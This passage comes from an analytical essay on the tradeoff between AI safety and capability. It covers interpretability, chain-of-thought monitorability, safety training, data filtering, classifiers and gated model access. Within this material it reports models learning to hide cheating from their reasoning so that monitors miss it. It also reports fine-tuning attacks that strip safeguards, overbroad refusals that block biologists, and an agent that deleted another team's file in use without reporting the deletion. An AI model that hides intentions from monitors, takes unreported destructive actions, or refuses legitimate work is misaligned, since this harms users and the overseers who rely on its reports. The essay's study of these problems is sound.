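By these fits, ten times as much computation reduces a left-to-right model's loss by 13% without concepts and by 15% with them. For diffusion models, the reductions are 11% and 15%. The extra loss from adding concepts therefore shrank in relative terms over the tested range. Madsen and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the extra loss is small and fixed, because the concept library put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage. The library has the same number of entries at every size, so it made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the improvement with scale look faster than it would be among larger models.

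The paper describes its experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude of computation, but the listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference could mean that using concepts raises loss more at larger scale, but known mistakes in training could also explain it. For example, the team hid too much of the text late in the main training run, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before further training restored it. Models without concepts were trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, so there is no comparable model at Steerling-8B's scale to help separate these explanations.

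The company instead compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six benchmarks for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
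| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The base model's score is 6.2 points, or about 11%, below the average of the other six, close to the company's figure of roughly 10%. After instruction training, the gap is 11.8 points, or 26%. These gaps reflect differences in data, computation and training methods as well as the effect of the concept layer. Steerling-8B used less computation, which widens the gaps, but its newer and better-filtered training text may give it an advantage over some of the older models.

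One smaller experiment did isolate part of the effect on performance. The team repeated a training run, adding phases that taught the model to respond when a developer strengthens a concept. Scores on five benchmarks changed by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, so adding this ability did little or no harm to performance.

### Complete circuits and named concepts

OpenAI's researchers found that interpretability reduces capability, while Guide Labs disputes that it does. They disagree partly because they measured different things. In OpenAI's weight-sparse model, researchers can follow every step from an opening quotation mark to the closing one. In Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, they can see how much each concept added to the score of the closing mark, but not how the network computed which concepts were present. That computation happens in an ordinary dense transformer, which contains most of the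 model's parameters.

Steerling-8B's attributions apply to everything the model writes, on any subject, whereas Gao and colleagues measured circuits for 20 small tasks and interpreted three of them by hand, which took about a day each. A person can follow Steerling-8B's computation only in its final step, and the weight-sparse models' computation only on simple tasks. The reported requirements, 4% of the parameters for Steerling-8B and at least 100 times the computation for the weight-sparse models, therefore correspond to different kinds of understanding. No experiment has yet shown that following the whole computation of a large language model takes few resources.

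### Shorter reasoning and what it reveals

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can monitor this text for signs of cheating or bias. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. The group came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

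Training can make a model's reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that penalised models when their reasoning revealed cheating. The models still cheated, but learned to leave their intentions out of the text. Developers who want to keep the reasoning informative may therefore have to give up a direct way to correct it.

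It can also mean paying for longer text. Every token takes computation, so developers train models to reason more briefly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied three such methods to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 15 combinations of model, method and length limit. They measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning on one question helped other models predict the answer to a similar question:

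faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, faithfulness is one third. Shorter reasoning significantly lowered this score in 11 of the 15 cases.

| Model | Training method | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target length in the prompt | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
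| Qwen3-4B | Reward for being shorter than other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for being shorter than other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the loss occurred because the models' answers became less consistent. Before the training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After one version of the training, it did so in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but that reasoning now predicted its answers poorly. Across the 15 cases, changes in faithfulness followed changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length.

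Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it with a method OpenAI researchers introduced in 2025, adding a misleading cue to a question and checking whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning alone that the cue had changed the answer. The score is higher when the monitor catches real influence and avoids false alarms, with a maximum of 1. When the cue was a user's opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter.

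The result was worse for medical questions with a cue, such as a claim that most doctors choose a certain wrong answer. Most training methods lowered the score by 0.1 or less, but the strictest length limit lowered it by more than 0.2 in all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Among the Qwen3-8B responses that followed the cue, the share whose reasoning ignored it rose from 6% to 40% under the same limit. These tests did not cover agents doing long tasks, where there may be more to monitor.

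### Restoring informative reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding definition of monitorability. A language model rated whether the reasoning contained every step needed to reach the answer and whether a person could understand it. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was trained to reason more briefly, its average rating on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. This drop is compatible with the milder results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, because a model can mention a cue in one sentence but may need many to give a complete argument.

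Anwar and colleagues then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative about its answer. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and rewarded each one by

ln(probability of its answer given this reasoning) − ln(average probability of that answer over all the sampled reasonings)

divided by the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 40% on average, the difference is ln 2, or 0.69. If any of the other reasonings would have led to the answer just as often, the difference is zero. The training concentrated on the least informative reasoning, and a penalty discouraged the model from giving its words private meanings.

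This recovered 56.3% of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80.2% of the tokens saved. Had rating and savings traded off linearly between the original and shortened models, the same recovery would have kept only 43.7% of the savings. Much of the apparent tradeoff therefore came from the method of shortening. On competition mathematics, the recovery was only 23.6% of the lost rating, with 72.5% of the savings kept. Accuracy on the mathematics problems and on a broad knowledge test stayed the same or improved.

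The method also partly reversed damage from training against a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the visible tests in programming problems while keeping its cheating out of its reasoning, so that a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheats. After they trained the model for informative reasoning, the monitor caught 37.4%, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model just for longer reasoning produced text of almost the same length as the informative reasoning, but raised the detection rate to only 3.9%.

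## Safety training and lost capability: formal results and experiments

Informative reasoning helps people catch a model's bad behaviour. Safety training aims to prevent the behaviour, usually by taking a model that is already capable and training it further to answer honestly and refuse harmful requests. To measure the alignment tax, researchers test the model before and after. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define

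alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

If the general score rises, the tax is negative. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models with automatically checkable rewards, applies the same definition to reasoning tests only. The definition is close to the everyday meaning of a tax, but it attributes every loss to safety training, even a loss that further training on any other narrow set of examples would have caused.

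Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, use "tax" differently. They push a model towards or away from one value, such as security, and measure how far its judgments about different values move together. They count any such coordinated shift as a tax, even a welcome one, because the developer didn't ask for it. A model could have a high tax in this sense without losing any skill.

### From small models to large ones

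Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study the alignment tax, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Askell's team found that mild measures, such as a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, did not reduce the performance of large models.

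OpenAI found a clearer loss of capability in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but it did worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI then mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept training on its original task. This recovered much of the loss, though some scores stayed below GPT-3's. Sun and colleagues point out that such mixing takes extra computation and adds settings that developers must tune.

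Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless by a similar method. The small models lost capability, but the largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved on questions asked without worked examples and did about as well as before on questions asked with them. Some of the gain may have come from learning to answer questions directly, which pretraining doesn't reliably teach.

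### The safety tax in reasoning models

In 2025, researchers again found a large loss of capability from safety training, this time in models trained to write out long chains of thought. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable on safety as other models. A developer may therefore want to repeat safety training after reasoning training.

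In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built from the same ordinary model. They trained each one for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal gives every question the same short line of thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain gives each question its own long chain of thought. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

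| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The average accuracy of s1.1-32B across GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after safety training with DirectRefusal. The ordinary model it was built from scored 40.8%, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. With SafeChain, the average fell only to 56.3%. Part of that drop comes from very few questions, since the fall from 40% to 30% on the AIME problems amounts to three questions out of 30.

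Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning and then for safety, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's accuracy by 8 points without making the model any safer, so at least some of the loss came from the training itself rather than from added safety. DirectRefusal may lower accuracy so much because it trains the model to think briefly. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts would have tested this, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

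### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that the style of the data caused the harm. Developers usually take safety examples from another model or from people, so the text differs from what the model being trained would write. Training on it changes how the model reasons, as well as making it more likely to refuse.

They therefore asked the model to restate each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a restatement ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text. They tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, with three safety datasets. They measured reasoning by the average score on four tests, and safety by the average share of safe responses on three others.

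| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, restated | Safety, original text | Safety, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. Restating the examples thus recovered 77% of the lost reasoning with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. A large part of the loss was an artifact of the data, but 9 to 16 points remained. With DirectRefusal, restating the examples also lowered the share of safe responses from 98.8% to 91.2% on one set of attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

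More safety data in the original style reduced reasoning further, but Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. They infer that the model can already distinguish harmful requests and that safety training mostly activates this ability. If so, training on a thousand examples may reduce reasoning more than necessary.

### Updates that avoid general skills

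Sun and colleagues kept the safety data as they were and changed the training step. An ordinary step moves the parameters against the safety gradient g, the direction in which the safety loss rises fastest. If r is the same kind of gradient for a test of general skill, a small parameter change Δ alters the general loss by about r·Δ. This is zero when Δ is at right angles to r. The method therefore removes the part of g that lies along r:

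new gradient = g − (g·u)u, where u = r/|r|

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of its general loss is r = (1, 0), and the gradient of its safety loss is g = (−3, 4). An ordinary safety-training step of size η lowers the safety loss by about 25η but raises the general loss by about 3η. Removing the component of g along r gives a new gradient, (0, 4). A step with this gradient lowers the safety loss by only about 16η, but it leaves the general loss unchanged as long as the steps are small. The method also removes this component when it would have improved general skill, as it would if g were (3, 4).

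In the main experiments, they protected two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and recalculated them during training. They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then by comparing better and worse answers. In the table, StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all five.

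| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary steps | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, projected steps | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, before | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ordinary steps | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
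| Llama3.1-8B, projected steps | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the projection removed nearly all of the loss in instruction following, with little change in safety. For Llama3.1-8B, it removed more than half of that loss but reduced safety on WildChat by 13.6 points.

Sun and colleagues report that the average gain over the original Qwen model rose from 34.0% to 42.7%. This headline result is weaker than it looks because it averages the percentage changes on ten tests, and SimpleQA alone accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points. A fall in the score on that test from 3.3 to 0.5 counts as a loss of 84%. Sun and colleagues themselves advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

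The projection also slows training. In one comparison, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, training with the projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. The projection protects only the skills the developer thinks to include. When Sun and colleagues protected truthfulness alone, the SimpleQA score recovered but instruction following got worse. The largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on much larger ones.

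### Removing dangerous subjects from the training data

A model trained to refuse questions that require dangerous knowledge still retains that knowledge, and anyone who can download the model can train it further until it answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons.

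Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version, which they used only for the final training stage of one model, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text more than once.

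The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects. When they had to judge each answer choice separately, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on tests of everyday reasoning and text comprehension, or on the parts of MMLU outside biology.

This is good evidence that the loss elsewhere was small, but small losses are hard to detect. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. O'Brien and colleagues also did not try to match the best models of similar size, so their tests can't show whether filtering would hold back a model capable of advanced research.

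The filtering was hard to undo. It held up through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, which scrambles a finished model's internal signals on dangerous subjects, had a similarly small effect on general scores. But it quickly failed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

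Within the removed subjects, the tradeoff is unavoidable, because the filter is meant to remove that knowledge. For example, one question in the test asks which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A biosecurity expert wants the model to answer it incorrectly, while a doctor developing a gene therapy wants the model to answer it correctly, so no better filter can satisfy both.

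The filtered models could still use information in their prompts, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. The same ability is a weakness in a model that anyone can download. Combining the filter with the scrambling method made the models much worse at using dangerous passages in the prompt, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined such passages with further training.

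### Steering a model's internal signals

Some researchers have tried to prove that safety must reduce capability. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies a technique that changes a model's internal signals while it runs. A developer compares the signals for good and bad behaviour, such as refusing and obeying harmful instructions, and computes a direction that separates them. The developer then multiplies this direction by a strength s and adds it to the signals, which pushes the model towards the good behaviour.

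They define alignment as the probability of a good response minus that of a bad one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If the starting values are B and P, their theorems give

alignment ≥ tanh(a·s + artanh B)

helpfulness ≤ P / (P + (1 − P) · c · (1 + k²s²/2))

where a, c and k are positive constants that depend on the model and the question. For small s, the guaranteed alignment rises roughly in proportion to s, while the limit on helpfulness falls in proportion to s². Doubling a weak push therefore doubles the guaranteed gain and quadruples the fall in the limit.

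Suppose a model obeys three-quarters of harmful requests, so B = −0.5, and answers 80% of other questions correctly. The limits below use a = 1, k = 0.5 and c = 0.45, which are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated.

| Strength s | Lowest possible alignment | Highest possible helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 40% |

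The upper limit on helpfulness is loose. It starts at 90%, although the model gets only 80% right, and it falls below 80% only when s exceeds about 3. Alignment is almost perfect by then, so in this example the theorems do not prove that a well-aligned model must lose helpfulness. In experiments with Meta's Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 changed alignment from negative to positive and modestly reduced accuracy on knowledge questions.

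The proofs also make two strong assumptions: that steering cleanly separates good answers from bad ones, and that it acts like random noise on unrelated questions. Wolf and colleagues found support for both in their measurements, but the second comes close to assuming the loss of helpfulness that the proofs are supposed to show. They note that ordinary training need not add such noise, because it adjusts the model in many small steps. The result therefore doesn't extend from steering to every way of making a model safe.

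These definitions of alignment and helpfulness are narrower than the ordinary ones. People usually call a model aligned if it acts well across many situations, but under this definition a model can score 1 by refusing harmful instructions even if it deceives its users. Helpfulness ordinarily also includes giving advice and writing text, tasks that often have no single correct answer.

### Systems that never make a false claim

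Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once, under their definitions of these terms. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

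The proof adapts Turing's argument that no program can always tell whether other programs will stop. Let A be a system that reads a program and outputs "stops", "doesn't stop" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and gives the same output for the same program. Let G be a program that passes its own code to A, then runs forever if A outputs "stops" and stops immediately otherwise.

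An accurate A can't answer "stops", because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. So G stops. "Doesn't stop" would therefore be false too, and A has to answer "don't know". But a person who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that G stops, and so solve a problem that A can't.

Building a better system B that solves G doesn't help, since someone can write a new program about B. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and to systems that give probabilities accurate to within 0.25. They also prove that for some questions about whether a program stops within T steps, an accurate and trusted system needs almost T steps to answer, while a person can give a short proof.

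Panigrahy and Sharan called accuracy "safety" in an earlier version of the paper. "Accuracy" is the better name, because a system that correctly explains how to make a poison is accurate and one that gets a film's release date wrong is not, yet most people would call the first more dangerous. The definition of human-level reasoning is equally strict, since a single unsolved puzzle disqualifies a system that outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The proven loss could be confined to odd programs that refer to the system itself.

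*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses related mathematics to argue that safety and generality can't both be maximised. It concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever", because no algorithm can carry a safety check forward through every change that a general system makes to itself. The paper counts a system as safe only if an algorithm can certify it permanently, whereas in ordinary usage a system can be safe even if nobody can certify it. A developer could also avoid the problem by preventing the system from rewriting itself, but would lose whatever the rewriting would have achieved.

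### Average bias and uncertainty about it

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses economic theory to study a possible conflict between two safety goals, alignment and interpretability. In the paper's example, a person wants an AI system to choose a number equal to θ, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Only the system can see θ, and it prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The person's loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and θ.

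The person doesn't know b but has a belief about it with mean m and variance v. Bergemann and colleagues call a system better aligned if m is lower, and more interpretable if v is lower. If the system may choose freely, the person's expected loss is m² + v, so an equal fall in one term makes up for a small rise in the other.

The person can do better by capping the system's choices. As long as the possible biases are not too large, the best cap is

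cap = 1 − √(m² + v)

The cap is 0.7 both when m = 0.3 with no uncertainty and when m = 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Better alignment can therefore make up for poorer interpretability, and vice versa, in deciding how much freedom to allow.

They still make each other more valuable. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its mean, and researchers then learn how to build a system whose bias is exactly the mean. Under the best cap, this lowers the expected loss by 0.0068 if the mean is 0.1, but by only 0.0009 if the mean is 0.3. The gain is smaller in the second case because the best cap gives a badly biased system so little freedom that knowing its exact bias hardly matters.

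Bergemann and colleagues assume that training which lowers the average bias leaves people less sure of the bias that remains, and they work out what a developer should do in that case. They cite experiments that make this tradeoff plausible, such as ones in which training improved a model's visible behaviour while hiding its failures, but they don't prove that better-aligned systems must be harder to predict.

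Their use of "interpretability" also differs from the usual one, which involves following a model's computation. Someone could test a system's behaviour thousands of times and become confident about its bias without following any of that computation. Even following every step of a small model could leave a person unsure how it would act in a new situation.

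## Safety and capability across released systems

Experiments on the alignment tax compare a model before and after safety training. Released systems also have safeguards outside the model, such as filters that scan its conversations and rules about who may use it. These safeguards leave the model's skills intact but can keep people from benefiting from those skills.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

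Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers, smaller models that block an answer when they detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested an early version that checked questions and answers separately. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refused conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

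Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared that design with three newer ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They measured safety by paying people to attack each system and counting the serious failures, defined as attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

| Design | Compute, relative to the early design | Production queries refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
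|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One check on both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if suspicious | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Model's own signals first, classifier if suspicious | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The newest design needs little extra computation because its first check is a weighted sum of signals that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier. The newest design adds about 0.8% to the computation needed to run a model, assuming the early design still adds about 23.7%.

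Refusals fell by about a third, less than the headline figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues' newest design refused 0.05% of production queries, compared with 0.073% for their own version of the early design. Their headline comparison is with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which gives a drop of 87%. The newest design refuses more queries than the two intermediate ones. It refuses about 140 more per million than the design with two classifiers, but uses an eighth of the compute.

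The gain in safety is less certain than the gain in compute. The newest design had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the early design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

These refusal rates count rightful and wrongful refusals together, so the newest classifiers wrongly refuse at most 0.05% of queries. An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher refusal rate for a few users. If biologists sent 1% of queries and received all the refusals, the classifiers would refuse 5% of their queries. Cunningham and colleagues found that the check on the model's own signals flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

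Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's traffic to check such figures, and the figures leave out people who expect a refusal and take their question elsewhere. A low refusal rate also doesn't show that a safeguard works, because a classifier that isn't running produces no refusals. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

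### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers had usually trained models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This works badly for dual-use questions, which can be asked for harmless or harmful purposes. For example, a worried tenant or a burglar might ask how burglars get past a certain kind of door lock, so a model that refuses fails the tenant and one that answers fully helps the burglar.

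In 2025 OpenAI began training its models on the safety of their answers. Under the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the reward rises with helpfulness and falls in proportion to how dangerous the answer is. If a user asks how to open a lock, a model can get a good reward by explaining that the lock is weak and recommending a better one, without giving instructions for opening it. The proportional penalty also discourages dangerous mistakes more strongly than minor ones.

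OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use questions, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the new method. OpenAI's controlled experiments are better evidence, and their results were in the same direction.

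Part of the apparent conflict between safety and helpfulness therefore came from allowing models only to comply or refuse. Later work has also tried to improve the remaining refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusal towards an explanation and a constructive alternative. None of this helps people with a good reason to need the dangerous details, such as a locksmith who has to open a door, because they get the same partial answer as a burglar.

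### One model with two sets of rules

Honest and malicious users can send a model the same request. Developing a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about growing a virus, and ten of them intend harm. Answering helps those ten, and refusing fails the other 9,990. A better classifier of requests can't separate the two groups, because their texts are identical. The same problem limits robust image classifiers when an adversary can alter pictures from two classes into the same picture.

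More information about the sender can ease the conflict. If the company can verify 6,000 of the honest researchers, and one of the ten harmful users also passes the check, answering only the people who pass helps one harmful user instead of ten. It still turns away 3,990 honest researchers.

Anthropic has used this approach for its most capable models. At first it gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos model, because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. It kept this arrangement for later versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model.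 Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) reports that Mythos does not have those safeguards. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to it.

When a safeguard stops a request to Fable, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead. Its answer may be slightly worse for a simple question and much worse for a research problem. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The newest classifiers on an earlier model refused 0.05% of queries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards also cover hacking. But they suggest that better classifiers don't always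 lead to fewer blocked requests, since a company may restrict a more dangerous model more broadly. Forrester also notes that Anthropic keeps all traffic for at least 30 days, which reduces privacy even for users whose requests are never blocked.

Much of the loss of usefulness affected biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 at first handed almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic accepted these false alarms because its tests had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In August it rewrote its classifiers' rules, which cut the number of biology questions handed over by about 85%. Much of the original loss of usefulness therefore came from crude rules. The new rules still block dual-use work in fields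 such as virology and toxicology, where it is hardest to tell a request's purpose from its content.

Verification programmes leave out people who can't easily prove their purpose. Anthropic describes its programmes as open to organisations, which favours an established laboratory over a student or independent researcher with the same question. Verification also shifts some of the risk to verified accounts, because a criminal may steal one or work for an organisation that has one.

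Fable and Mythos are also a rare example of the same model with and without a safety measure. Giving both the same biology and cybersecurity tasks would measure how much Fable's safeguards reduce its performance in those fields. It would not measure the alignment tax of any training the two share, and few outsiders have the access to Mythos needed to run the test.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

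Another way to look for a tradeoff is to check whether more capable released models score better or worse on safety. Ren and colleagues did this with dozens of chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on several capability tests into one score, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, where 1 means both put the models in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

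Scores on many safety benchmarks rose strongly with capability, including tests of truthfulness, knowledge of ethics, quality of conversation and resistance to fixed sets of misleading questions. Correlations with capability were low for tests of social bias and for attacks adapted to each model. They were negative for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and for dangerous knowledge, where a safer model knows less. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety.

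Whether a safety property appears to improve with capability can depend on how it is measured. Ren and colleagues found that calibration rose with capability when they used the Brier score, but correlated only weakly with capability when they measured calibration error directly. The Brier score also depends on refinement error, which falls as predictions better separate events that happen from those that don't, so a more capable model can score better without being better calibrated.

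Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation close to zero. A high correlation also doesn't show that safety measures don't reduce capability. If a company trains three models and releases only the versions with safety training, a correlation across the released models doesn't compare them with the versions that lack it.

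| Model | Capability before safety training | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 47 | 20 | 40 |
| Medium | 70 | 67 | 40 | 60 |
| Large | 90 | 87 | 60 | 80 |

Safety and capability have a perfect positive correlation across the released models, even though every model had an alignment tax of 3 points. People who see only the released versions can't detect this tax. A negative correlation can also wrongly suggest a tradeoff, because the most capable models may come from companies that put less effort into safety.

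### Agents that cheat

Newer models often work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and one measure of their safety is how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests this in 25 scenarios, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

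| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
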